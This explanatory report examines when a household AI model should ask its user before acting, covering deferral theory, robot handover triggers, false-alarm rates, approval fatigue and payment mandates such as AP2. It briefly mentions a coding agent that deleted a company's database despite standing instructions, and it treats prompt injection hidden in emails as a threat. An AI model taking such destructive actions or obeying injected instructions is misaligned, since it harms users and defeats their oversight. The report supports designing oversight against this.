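With ten features, still a crude description for a personal assistant, both bounds allow the agent to ask about more than half of its decisions. The 2024 bound also contains a factor of log *T*, about 14 here, which would raise even the 100,000 above a million. An assistant that takes ten actions a day would need 274 years to take a million. The bounds are worst-case limits, so a real assistant might ask far less often, but the theorems do not guarantee this. They do show that each added feature makes it harder for a case to count as familiar.

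The baseline in these theorems contains only answered questions. If the agent acts without asking, it never stores the action as a case, however often the action passes without complaint. An assistant that followed the algorithm could buy the wrong coffee filters for a year without those purchases counting as evidence for them. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a profile built from purchases the agent only observed. It also depends on the quality of the mentor's answers, so if the user approves requests without thinking, the agent learns to act just as carelessly.

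The 2025 paper also changes the agent's task. In the 2024 model, the agent and the mentor face the same sequence of situations, and the agent only has to avoid catastrophe. In the 2025 model, an action can lead to a state the agent can't recover from, such as an emptied bank account, and the agent must do useful work as well as stay safe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues prove that, even without a chance to start again, the agent's average shortfall against the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help both still go to zero.

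They do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use. It has to measure the distance between situations perfectly, which amounts to a flawless detector of unfamiliar cases, and no such detector exists. It also starts with no knowledge and learns only by asking. They suggest an initial set of data could greatly reduce the number of questions. For a household assistant, that data could be the user's own past decisions, provided the user really made them.

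### Robots that ask when a state is novel or risky

Robotics researchers have tested combined triggers. In *interactive imitation learning*, a robot learns to copy a person, who takes over when it struggles. If the person decides when to step in, they have to watch constantly. *Robot-gated* methods leave that decision to the robot.

ThriftyDAgger, from 2021, is an early method of this kind with two conditions. As Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) explain in *ThriftyDAgger*, the robot hands over control if its current state is novel or if it is risky:

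- *Novelty* is disagreement among several versions of the robot's policy, each of which learned from a different random sample of the human demonstrations. The robot calculates how much their proposed movements vary.
- *Risk* is 1 minus the estimated chance that the robot will complete the task from its current state, with later successes counting for less.

Hoque and colleagues added risk because novelty alone misses steps that are familiar but delicate. A feeding robot brings a fork close to someone's mouth at every meal, so the state is not new, but it leaves little room for error. Similarly, a household assistant may enter the electricity company's account number every month, but one wrong digit would still send the money elsewhere.

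The person sets a budget for interruptions, such as 1% of time steps, and the robot derives its thresholds from that. It sets the novelty threshold so that only 1% of the states it has visited exceed it, and sets the risk threshold the same way. After an interruption, the person keeps control until the robot's proposed movement is close to theirs and its risk is below the median. This makes it harder for the robot to regain control than to keep it, so the two don't swap back and forth. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that thresholds only control how often a robot asks, so the method works only as well as its estimates of novelty and risk.

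In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Removing either condition made the robot less successful:

| Rule for handing over | Success alone | Success with help | Human actions per training episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel or risky | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 43.6 |
| Risky only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 35.1 |
| Novel only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 7.8 |
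| Person decides | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 20.3 |

The comparison with novelty alone is not quite fair, because the combined rule gave the robot more than five times as much human help to learn from in each episode. Extra help is a less convincing explanation for the difference in results between the combined rule and risk alone, because the amounts of help were closer.

In a further test, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 under the next best method. The participants found 33 pairs of cards instead of 21, so fewer and better-timed interruptions helped both the people and the robots. On a real surgical robot routing a cable around pegs, the policy trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded alone in 12 of 15 attempts, compared with 10 of 15 for a policy trained with a person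 choosing when to intervene.

The novelty measure is a form of self-uncertainty, despite its name. The robot keeps no profile to compare a state with. It treats a state as new when its own policies disagree, which they tend to do where they were trained on few demonstrations, much as the variance of a Gaussian process grows with distance from its training data. The experiment therefore shows that two internal estimates can work better than one, but it does not show how much a separate record of the user's past would add.

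Newer methods have moved away from both estimates. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a separate model to estimate how much of the task is complete from the robot's camera feed and the instruction. The robot asks for help if this estimate drops sharply over the last 75 steps, as when the robot lets go of a block, or if it shows no upward trend over the last 225. Because the estimate doesn't come from the robot's own policy, the same settings work for different robots and need no adjustment as the policy learns.

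On four simulated tasks, this rule separated failed attempts from successful ones with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96, the highest of the six methods compared. A novelty method, which scores how far the current view is from normal ones, was competitive in some comparisons where the aim was to stop early. On four real tasks with 20 trials each, the final policies succeeded in 51 of 80 trials with Reward-DAgger, 42 with ThriftyDAgger, and 44 with a method that uses the policy's own uncertainty. These differences could be due to chance. ThriftyDAgger and the uncertainty method also often interrupted attempts that were going well.

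Reward-DAgger reacts only after something has gone wrong, and Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık warn that this limits its use where failures are hard to undo. It would suit a household assistant that is stuck on a web form. It would react too late to stop a transfer to a scammer, because the task would appear to be progressing steadily until the money was gone.

Another recent approach, *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), chooses what help a robot requests based on the kind of uncertainty it faces. The robot predicts the outcomes of several possible movements, describes them in words, and uses a vision-language model to judge which of them fits the instruction, with "none of the above" always an option. Conformal prediction then narrows the list. As in KnowNo, the robot acts if one movement remains and asks what the user meant if several options do. If only "none of the above" remains,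 it asks a person to take over and teach it. In ambiguous situations, the method improved results by 30% over earlier ones that used the model's confidence without adjusting it.

The option of rejecting every candidate matters for agents too. An assistant that compares only two oat drinks can become very sure that one is better, even when the user wants neither.

### Confidence against novelty in 19 environments

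*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison of confidence with novelty. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench, pairs a novice program with an expert program. The novice has mastered a set of training tasks and is then given different ones, such as larger mazes, harder levels of a video game or blocks in new colours. At every step, a rule determines which program chooses the next action. The developer must choose the rule without access to the expert or the new tasks.

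They tested 23 methods in 19 environments and evaluated more than 2,600 rules. Each method's score combines its results over a range of penalties for asking the expert, so a method can't get the best score by always asking. Five methods used the novice's confidence, for example the probability of its preferred action or the gap between its two best options. The novelty methods used Deep SVDD, a network that learns to map familiar inputs into a small sphere and treats anything outside it as new. The network's input was the raw scene, the novice's internal features, its action probabilities or some mixture of these.

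Even the most successful methods came first in only 3 of the 19 environments. Confidence-based methods clearly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, mainly the video games and the robot tasks. Asking at random, with only the frequency tuned, also beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

This is a poor result for novelty, but it doesn't show how well a user's profile would work. All the novelty methods relied on the same detector. The tasks after training were also all new to the novice, so newness may have been a poor predictor of which steps would go wrong. By contrast, most of what a household assistant does is routine, so an unusual payment stands out. The benchmark also measures whether an agent is able to do a task, and an assistant can be fully able to make a payment but still pay the wrong person.

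Another result favours combining information from both sources. Danesh and colleagues also trained rules by trial and error, with full access to the expert and the new tasks, to estimate the best possible performance. In 15 of the 19 environments, these rules did better when given the scene itself than when given only the novice's internal features or action probabilities, so the novice's signals evidently left out some information about when it needed help. Starting from these trained rules also brought large gains in 10 environments, which suggests that a single threshold on a single score is too simple.

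### Either, both, or a weighted sum

Suppose each trigger independently catches 60% of the actions that the user would object to and fires on 5% of the others. An agent that asks when either fires catches 84% of the unwanted actions and raises false alarms on 9.75% of the rest. An agent that asks only when both fire catches 36%, with false alarms on 0.25%. If the triggers tend to fire on the same actions, as in a Gaussian process, asking when either fires adds fewer catches and fewer false alarms over using one trigger alone.

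Deferring when either trigger fires leads to more handovers, as ThriftyDAgger illustrates. With a budget of 1%, it handed over control for novelty in 1.15% of steps and for risk in 0.79%, so the total was nearly twice the budget. A developer who wants to keep the total at 1% has to divide the budget between the triggers. Requiring both triggers to fire makes sense mainly where questions are very disruptive and mistakes do little harm. It is a bad rule for bank transfers, because an agent that confidently misreads a request would not defer, even if the payment was unusual.

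A weighted sum can also take account of two moderate warnings. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for a classifier that should decline both difficult cases and cases from outside its training data. It declines when

(1 − *b* − *c*) × (1 − confidence) + *b* × *P*(*x* | outside) / *P*(*x* | normal) > *c*

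Here *c* is the penalty for declining a normal case and *b* is the penalty for accepting an outside one. The left side adds the model's uncertainty about its answer to a measure of how much more typical the case is of outside data than of normal data. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives the same kind of sum under three different definitions of the goal.

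Applied to the household assistant, "normal" would mean actions the user wants, and "outside" would mean actions from some other source, such as a thief. Let *b* be 0.05 and *c* be 0.10, which gives doubt a weight of 0.85:

| Action | Confidence | Ratio | Weighted sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly order | 99% | 0.2 | 0.02 | Act |
| Oat drink | 50% | 0.2 | 0.44 | Ask |
| €2,400 payment | 99% | 40 | 2.01 | Ask |
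| Slightly odd order | 93% | 1 | 0.11 | Ask |

The last order shows how adding the two contributions differs from the "either" rule. Doubt contributes 0.06 and the ratio 0.05, so neither reaches 0.10 alone, but their sum does.

Narasimhan and colleagues also show that confidence alone can fail completely. In their example, a classifier assigns equal probability to every category it knows. Its confidence doesn't change with the chance that an input belongs to a category missing from its training data, so no confidence threshold can identify the cases it should decline.

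The formula has two drawbacks for an agent. One is that it needs the probability of an action among unwanted ones, which a profile of normal behaviour can't supply. The other is that every wrong answer costs the same, which is why the rule asks about the oat drink. A way around the second problem is to turn both signals into the probability *p* in the cost rule. Let *u* be the chance that the agent misread the instruction, and *v* the chance that the user would object even though the agent read it correctly. Then

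*p* = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *v*

and the agent asks if *p* × *L* > *c*, where *c* is again the cost of a question in euros. If *u* is 0.01% and *v* is 0.1% for the €2,400 payment, *p* is about 0.11% and the expected loss is €2.64, so the assistant asks. For the oat drink, *p* is about 50% but the expected loss is only €0.40, so it doesn't.

Self-uncertainty is mainly evidence about *u*, and deviation about *v*, but *u* and *v* can't be estimated entirely separately. If the agent misreads €240 as €2,400, the error makes the payment unusual, so a high deviation score should raise *u* as well. An agent that ignores this will be too confident in its reading when the payment looks unusual.

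A developer could instead train a model to learn the best combination from past cases, but such a rule may fail in unfamiliar ones. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) tested rules that had learned which medical images to pass to a human expert. When the researchers added noise or blur to the images, the rules became more sensitive to the penalty set for referral. For one of them, lowering that penalty sometimes led to fewer referrals. Since the deviation trigger exists to handle unfamiliar cases, it may be safer to let a very high deviation score stop the agent even when the learned rule would let it continue.

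### Evidence from language-model agents

A search of preprints posted since September 2025 found no study that tested both triggers on the same language-model agent with real users' histories. The closest work is on predicting permissions. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the model's confidence drew on the user's earlier answers, so it already mixed self-uncertainty with the user's past, and they did not calculate a separate deviation score.

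*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) compared language models' decisions about mobile app permissions with those of real people. Personalised decisions matched the user's own 70.42% of the time. After the researchers took into account users' comments on the disagreements, the success rate was between 79% and 99%, so users could accept the model's choice in some of the mismatches. The paper recommends handing uncertain decisions to the user, but it too leaves open whether comparing decisions with the user's history would identify different decisions to hand over.

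A direct test would record both scores for every action an agent proposes over several months, with the triggers set to produce the same number of questions. Researchers could then count how many unwanted actions each trigger stopped, how many both stopped, and whether a combination stopped more with the same number of questions. They would also have to ask users about a random sample of the actions that neither trigger stopped, because the results would otherwise leave out the mistakes that both missed.

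## Setting the threshold and choosing the check

A deviation score becomes a trigger only when the developer sets a threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the actions the user would reject but also raises more false alarms. Because unwanted actions are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the household assistant takes 10,000 actions, and the user would reject 10 of them. A trigger that catches 90% of the unwanted actions and wrongly flags 5% of the others raises about 509 alarms, of which 9 are right. That is 1.8%. In general,

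share of alarms that are right = *r* × *d* / (*r* × *d* + (1 − *r*) × *f*)

where *r* is the share of actions that the user would reject, *d* the share of those that the trigger catches, and *f* the share of ordinary actions that it wrongly flags. Catching all ten unwanted actions would raise the result only to 2.0%, but cutting wrongful flags to 0.5% raises it to about 15%. For half of the alarms to be right, the trigger could wrongly flag only one ordinary action in 1,100.

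*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that detects intruders on computer systems. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the quality of the detector while ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate, rather than the share of intrusions caught, limits how useful the software can be.

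The rate in the example, 10 in 10,000, is not unusually low. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City (2026) puts counterfeit fraud on US debit cards in 2023 at 2.2 to 8.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent), depending on network type. The rate for an agent could be higher, because agents also make mistakes unrelated to theft.

An alarm that is usually wrong may still be worth raising. A 1.8% chance that the user objects is about three times the cost rule's 0.56% threshold for a €90 mistake, though well below the threshold for a €9 mistake. But at ten actions a day, 509 alarms mean the user gets a question about every two days for almost three years, and the cost rule assumes that the user reads the last question as carefully as the first.

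### False declines in card payments

Banks have the same problem on a larger scale. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017) examined the system that the Spanish bank BBVA was using. At a setting that caught 89% of fraudulent payments, only 11.7% of its alarms were right, and it wrongly flagged 289,124 of 1.85 million payments.

Those payments all came from cards that had seen fraud, where about one payment in 43 was fraudulent. Across the bank's full set of 900 million payments, about one in 7,400 was. If the system had flagged genuine payments at the same rate across the full set, only one alarm in 1,300 would have been for a fraudulent payment, so a bank needs a much stricter threshold when it monitors all its customers.

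Online shops reject an average of 5.2% of orders because they suspect fraud, according to the Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026). About two-thirds of the merchants in its survey estimated that they wrongly challenge 2% to 10% of orders. These estimates are rough because a shop seldom learns whether an order it rejected was genuine.

False declines also drive customers away. Javelin Strategy & Research's *Overcoming False Positives*, a white paper from the mid-2010s, reports that 15% of cardholders had a payment declined on suspicion of fraud within a year, for a total of $118 billion. Of those cardholders, 26% then shopped less with the merchant and 32% stopped altogether. Riskified, which sells fraud screening, sponsored the paper, and the $118 billion overstates lost sales because many customers pay another way. Visa's *A tale of two transactions*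 (2024) reports that customers are 2.5 times less likely to use a card again after more than three declines. Its example is a woman who spends a bonus on an electric car, a genuine purchase that is highly unusual for her.

### Approval fatigue

If an agent asks too often, its users may keep using it but stop reading its questions. The most detailed figures are for Claude Code, a coding agent that asks permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

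Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of user carelessness than a high approval rate. A perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of requests if 999 in 1,000 were harmless. In each session of the experiment, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to support replacing most approval requests with an automated check, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. But low stakes alone don't explain why they did worse as the session went on.

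If a user catches only 13.6% of bad actions when asked, the cost rule's threshold for a €90 loss rises from 0.56% to 4.1%. The alarm that was right 1.8% of the time now falls below the threshold and is no longer worth raising. False alarms use up attention that the user needs for the real ones.

Many users turn off an agent's requests for permission. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking.

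People might pay closer attention if an agent asked them fewer questions and only about more unusual actions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% approved requests by default, but 63.6% looked more closely when a request was unexpected. This favours a deviation trigger, but an action can be far from the user's past behaviour without surprising them, as when they have just asked the assistant to pay a roofer for the first time.

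Yan's simulated day is less encouraging. One group of participants had to approve all 18 of the agent's actions, and they approved 40% of the seven that went beyond the user's requests. A second group saw only ten requests, because a model had cleared the rest. Seven of the ten were for unrequested actions, and this group approved 46% of those seven. Participants who had written their own rules approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw. So people did not become stricter when they saw fewer requests and a larger share were for unrequested actions. But 18 requests may be too few to cause fatigue, and some participants may have welcomed the extras, such as travel insurance for $12.

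Salerno and colleagues also advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect only a habit of clicking.

### When to check during a long task

The timing of a question affects how much work it saves. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise agents. Most checked the result and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid everything from that point.

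The researchers turned this sequence into a model of when the agent should pause. For each possible time of the next check, it adds up

time to check + Σ *P*(first error at step *m*) × (time to find it + time to correct it + time to redo step *m* and all later steps)

and then adds the expected time for the rest of the task. Later checks mean fewer interruptions but more steps to search and redo. In one of their shopping tasks, each of eight steps succeeds 87.5% of the time, so the chance of at least one error by the end is 66%. Redoing a step takes 20 seconds. If the first step goes wrong, the agent has to redo 160 seconds of work when the only check is at the end, but only 40 seconds when there is a check after step two. An algorithm starts from the last step and works backwards to find the schedule with the lowest expected time.

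In a test of the schedules, 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with intermediate checks, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end. Most participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks. These checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but late errors took 4.5% longer to deal with.

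Zhou and colleagues compared only runs that contained an error, so the saving applies only to tasks that go wrong. In a task that goes well, each extra check adds time. Their model also includes only time and relies on the agent being able to redo any step, which is possible with a shopping basket but not with a bank transfer. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest exploring mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

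In the model, each step can have its own chance of success, so a developer could lower this chance when a step is unusual for the user. If the household assistant had picked an unfamiliar payee, it would then check before filling in the rest of the payment, and again just before the money left the account.

### Four ways to set a threshold

The simplest policy is to use one threshold for everyone, such as asking about every new payee. Suppose two users each make 20 payments a month. The first pays someone new 2% of the time. The second, who freelances and arranges care for a parent, pays someone new 15% of the time. On average, the assistant would ask the first user one question every two and a half months and the second user three a month.

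Setting a separate threshold for each user evens out how often users are asked, but it leaves those with more variable behaviour less protected from mistakes. Suppose two users' grocery orders both average €80, with a standard deviation of €15 for the first user and €60 for the second. An assistant that asks about orders more than three standard deviations above the user's average has a threshold of €125 for the first user and €260 for the second. If it mistakenly prepares a €200 order for each, only the first user gets a question.

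An *interruption budget* fixes how many questions the agent may ask, as ThriftyDAgger does for robots. Users can easily understand a setting such as two questions a week. But the agent may use its questions on trivial matters in a quiet week, and run out in a week when a thief has the user's phone. A budget works for low-stakes actions, provided that questions about high-stakes actions don't count towards it.

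The threshold can also fall as the stakes rise, as the cost rule recommends. Wedge and colleagues trained a model on the BBVA data with 236 features, many of them drawn from the card's history. When they applied one threshold to all payments, false alarms fell from 289,124 under the bank's system to 53,592, and the number of missed frauds hardly changed. But the missed frauds were larger, so the total cost rose from about €445,000 to €678,000. When they instead multiplied each payment's fraud probability by its amount and applied the threshold to the result, false alarms rose to 133,254, still 54% below the bank's system, and the total cost fell to €255,000.

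These figures count only the bank's losses, not the customer's wasted time and embarrassment. A false alarm on a €90 purchase costs the bank about €0.79 on average, because it loses its 1.75% fee on the half of blocked purchases that customers are assumed to abandon. A developer who considered only its own costs could similarly choose a threshold that makes the agent ask users too often.

The best threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. Claude Code's automated check has two stages. A fast filter wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower review of the flagged ones reduces this to 0.4%. But the review also raises the share of dangerous actions the check misses from 6.6% to 17%, in a small test of 52 real cases. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task, so most false alarms lead only to another attempt. According to Anthropic,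 the agent stops and turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

A household assistant could use a similar first response. If an invoice contains a new account number, the assistant could compare it with the number on the company's website before asking the user. Because this check takes little effort, a lower threshold is practical.

### Who gets the most false alarms

People with irregular lives look unusual more often, and in card payments this is clearest for travellers. For *Investigation of 3-D Secure's Model for Fraud Detection*, Ali (2020) made test purchases through the system that banks use to authenticate online card payments. In the card's home region, the system declined fewer than 5% of ordinary payments, but 40% when one factor changed, such as the amount or the data about the buyer's computer. In a foreign region, it declined about 60% with no other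 change, and nearly all when the amount or the computer data also changed. A traveller paying for a hotel on a borrowed laptop would therefore probably be declined.

FICO, which sells fraud-detection software, reports in *To Boost Customer Centricity, Focus on Your High Spenders* that the top 20% of accounts by spending accounted for about 75% of the value of wrongly declined purchases. But these accounts also made 70% of all purchases by value, so their share of false declines is only slightly higher than their share of spending.

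The argument that a single threshold disadvantages people with irregular incomes or caring duties rests more on reasoning than on measurement. A freelancer may pay several overdue bills on the day a client pays. Someone who cares for a parent may shop for two households and order medicine at three in the morning. Under a single threshold, these users get more questions than others, and if each question makes them less attentive to the next, each one also protects them less.

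The assistant could let users announce a change, such as a week's trip to Portugal, and adjust its expectations until they return. A thief could make the same announcement, so the assistant should require proof of identity before adjusting anything.

Developers can also measure false alarms separately for different groups. *Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021) did this for a system that asks customers to scan their payment card. In 310 scans of genuine cards on five phone models, the system wrongly flagged seven, spread evenly across cheap and expensive phones. Seven errors are too few to rule out a difference, but a developer with thousands of users could make the same comparison more confidently.

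### Matching the response to the problem

An alarm can lead to four main responses, which suit different explanations of an unusual action.

| Response | What happens | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | The agent waits for the user to approve or refuse | A genuine instruction whose consequences the user may not have accepted | The user may approve without reading |
| Preview | The agent shows the result before carrying out the action | An instruction the agent may have misread | The user may not notice a wrong detail |
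| Delay with the right to cancel | The agent announces the action and carries it out later unless the user objects | Small doubts about an action the user requested | The user may miss the notice |
| Step-up check | The user confirms on a second device or logs in again | A thief who is using the phone | A user who has been deceived will pass |

A *step-up check* is a stronger confirmation that the agent requires only when a risk score is high. It must rely on something a thief doesn't have, so a code sent to a stolen phone adds no protection. Step-up checks do little against instructions hidden in an email, because the real user has the phone and will pass the check. In that case, the agent should show the user where the instruction or account number came from.

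Even a well-designed step-up check can fail if the user doesn't read it, and the user may then be responsible for the loss. *Banking app prompt contained clear warnings that transaction was a scam*, a case from New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman Scheme, describes a customer who approved a card payment in his bank's app without reading the details. The app showed an overseas merchant and an amount in a foreign currency, neither of which matched what he thought he was doing. The ombudsman found that he had not taken reasonable care, so the bank did not have to reimburse him.

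Genuine users sometimes fail these checks. In the card-scanning test, six of the seven wrongly flagged scans passed when the researchers scanned the card again, but the system rejected the remaining card every time. Its owner would need another way to prove their identity.

A delay demands less from the user than a question. Suppose a notice costs €0.05 in attention, and the user cancels 70% of the actions they object to. The expected costs are then:

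- acting at once: *p* × *L*
- delaying: €0.05 + 0.3 × *p* × *L*
- asking: €0.50, if the user always answers correctly

A delay costs least when the expected loss, *p* × *L*, is between about €0.07 and €1.50. The choice of oat drink has an expected loss of €0.40, so the assistant could pick one and give the user until the evening to change it. The €2,400 payment has an expected loss of €2.40, so the assistant should ask the user first. If the user gets so many notices that they catch only one bad action in ten, a delay is never the best choice.

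A delay is suitable only if the user has requested the action, because silence is not permission.

The assistant usually can't tell which explanation for a deviation is correct, so for expensive actions it should combine checks. Before paying the roofer, it could show the payee and amount on a second device and require a fingerprint there to approve both. This covers a stolen phone, a misread amount and missing permission in one interruption.

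### What a question should show

When an agent asks for permission, it should describe what the action will do. In 31 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the agent's request gave the user too little information to decide properly, often because it showed a command but not how the command would affect the user's files. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. Similarly, a household assistant's request to "submit the form" is too vague if submitting it sends €2,400 to a stranger.

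The question should also make clear whether the user can undo the action, as Salerno and colleagues recommend, and give the reason for asking. For the roofer, the assistant could write:

> Pay €2,400 to Berg Roofing? You can't cancel this payment once it's sent. I'm asking because you have never paid this company and haven't made a payment above €200 in the past year.

The reason shows the user which details to check, but they may still not look. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command. For the largest payments, the assistant could ask the user to type the amount, which is harder to do by reflex than pressing a button. Because typing takes more effort, this is practical only if such questions are rare.

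The answers a check offers matter too. A user might refuse a payment because the amount is wrong, because the account belongs to someone else, or because they don't want to pay a deposit at all. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users reject a single action without rejecting the whole approach. If users can only answer yes or no, the assistant may abandon a payment that needed only a corrected amount, or retry an unwanted payment from another account.

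## Spending limits and other fixed boundaries

The triggers described so far depend on an estimate of how likely the user is to object, but a fixed limit does not. If the household assistant may spend at most €100 without asking, it can place a €90 order on its own but must ask before placing a €140 one, regardless of who the user is or what they bought last year.

A fixed spending limit applies the cost rule as if the user were equally likely to object to every payment. If a question costs €0.50 and an unwanted payment costs the user its full amount, a limit of €100 is right only if the user would object to one payment in 200. For regular bills, where they might object to one in 500, the limit should be €250. For first payments to new payees, where they might object to one in 20, it should be €10. With a single limit of €100, the agent therefore asks too often about regular bills and too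 rarely about first payments to new payees.

### What each limit stops and misses

| Limit | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per purchase | €2,400 sent instead of €240 | Many small purchases |
| Amount per day or month | A quick run of purchases | A slow loss that stays under the limit in every period |
| Number of payments | An agent that keeps repeating the same order | A single large payment |
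| Type of merchant | Spending at a casino | Gift cards from a supermarket |
| Approved payees | A payment to a stranger | The wrong goods from the usual shop |
| Expiry date | Use of a permission the user has forgotten | Anything before that date |

If the only limit is €50 per purchase, an agent can still spend €2,400 of the user's money in 48 purchases. A daily limit of €150 would spread that loss over 16 days, which gives the user time to notice. If the daily limit resets at midnight, the agent can spend €150 just before and another €150 just after. A limit on any 24-hour period prevents this.

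Several limits together put a ceiling on the total loss:

largest possible loss = the smaller of *T* and *K* × min(*N* × *A*, *B*)

If a user limits an agent to €50 per purchase, five purchases a day and €150 a day in total, and the permission expires after 14 days, the user can lose at most 14 × €150 = €2,100. Adding a €400 limit on total spending reduces the maximum loss to €400. This maximum holds even if a thief controls the agent, provided the thief can't change the limits or pay by another route.

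Dakota, a payments company, explains in its developer documentation that when each payee has a separate budget, every new payee increases the total an agent can spend. With five payees at €100 each, the agent can spend €500, even though nobody has changed any individual budget. Dakota therefore requires an overall limit before anyone can add a payee, but always allows payees to be removed, because that can only reduce spending.

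The same approach works for actions that don't involve money. A user could let an assistant email only people in their contacts, move files to the trash but not delete them, or cancel no more than one appointment a day. These limits have similar gaps, since an assistant allowed to email any contact can still send a medical report to the user's accountant.

A limit is only reliable if the language model can't override it. Standing instructions alone didn't stop a coding agent from deleting a company's database.

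### The Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a published specification for recording what a user has authorised an agent to buy. It uses *mandates*, digitally signed records that shops and payment companies can check. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate covers how it pays. If the user is present, they approve the exact purchase. If they want the agent to buy something later, they sign an *open* mandate that lists conditions, and the process has four steps:

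1. The agent drafts the conditions and repeats back to the user what it thinks it should buy.
2. A *trusted surface*, a screen that runs on ordinary code instead of a language model, shows the conditions. The user confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface creates the signed mandate.
3. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a *closed* mandate with the exact items, amount and payee.
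4. The shop checks the items against the open mandate, and the provider of the payment credentials, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment. If the payment breaks a condition, the provider doesn't release the credentials.

These checks must also run in ordinary code. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every language model as a potential attacker and rely on the conditions to limit the damage.

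AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists conditions for the amount, total budget, frequency, number of payments, payees, payment method and dates. The checkout mandate can also name the acceptable products and shops. For the weekly groceries, a user could allow one payment a week to one shop for 12 weeks, with limits of €120 per payment and €1,200 in total. A €140 order would fail the check, and the shop or wallet could bring the user back to approve it. A €118 order for the wrong products would pass unless the mandate listed the acceptable ones.

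The amount limits are in the payment mandate, which goes to the wallet, the card network and the shop's payment processor. The shop receives the checkout mandate instead. If it knew the user's limit, it could raise its price to just below that amount.

The documentation recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and its sample mandates last one hour. A mandate for weekly groceries has to last for months, so a thief has much longer to misuse it. The agent also writes the conditions. If the user asks for a €100 limit and the agent drafts one of €1,000, the mistake stands unless the user notices it at the confirmation screen. The documentation defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as an example, so a developer could confuse euros with cents and set a limit 100 times too high or too low.

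None of the listed conditions depends on the user's past purchases or refers to a type of merchant. Developers may define new conditions, but a shop or wallet that doesn't recognise a condition must treat it as failed. A mandate with the condition "only if the amount is normal for this user" would therefore work only where every party that checks it could calculate whether the amount was normal.

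The user's history can still influence a payment in two ways. A payment mandate has an optional field for risk signals, which the trusted surface collects when it creates the mandate, and the documentation doesn't restrict what these signals are. The card issuer, the shop or the wallet may also demand further proof from the user before the payment goes through. An issuer that compares payments with the cardholder's past could use the same comparison to decide when to demand this proof.

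Adoption of AP2 was still early in mid-2026. Lumar (2026), a software vendor that tracks such standards, reported that Google had donated AP2 in April to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. By 28 July, Lumar had found early pilots but no verified use in production by other companies.

### Card network programmes

The card networks are building similar controls into their own systems. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), several have announced schemes that replace the card number with a single-purpose token for the agent. The consumer can set spending and usage limits on the token, and these limits still apply if someone steals it.

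American Banker's *Banks need to be at the table* compares the two largest schemes. Mastercard's Agent Pay ties an agent to an individual cardholder through the tokens that already protect mobile payments. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses digital signatures so that a shop can check that an agent is legitimate. But a legitimate agent can misread an instruction, so this check doesn't show that the user wanted the purchase.

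Mastercard also has a record of what the consumer authorised, called Verifiable Intent. According to Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent*, each party sees only the details it needs, and banks and shops can use the record to check for fraud or settle disputes. Mastercard recognises in a separate report that such records have limits, since each payment may be technically authorised while a series of the agent's actions no longer reflects what the user intended. For example, an assistant with permission to buy household supplies could buy washing powder every week, even when the user already had plenty, without exceeding a limit on any single purchase.

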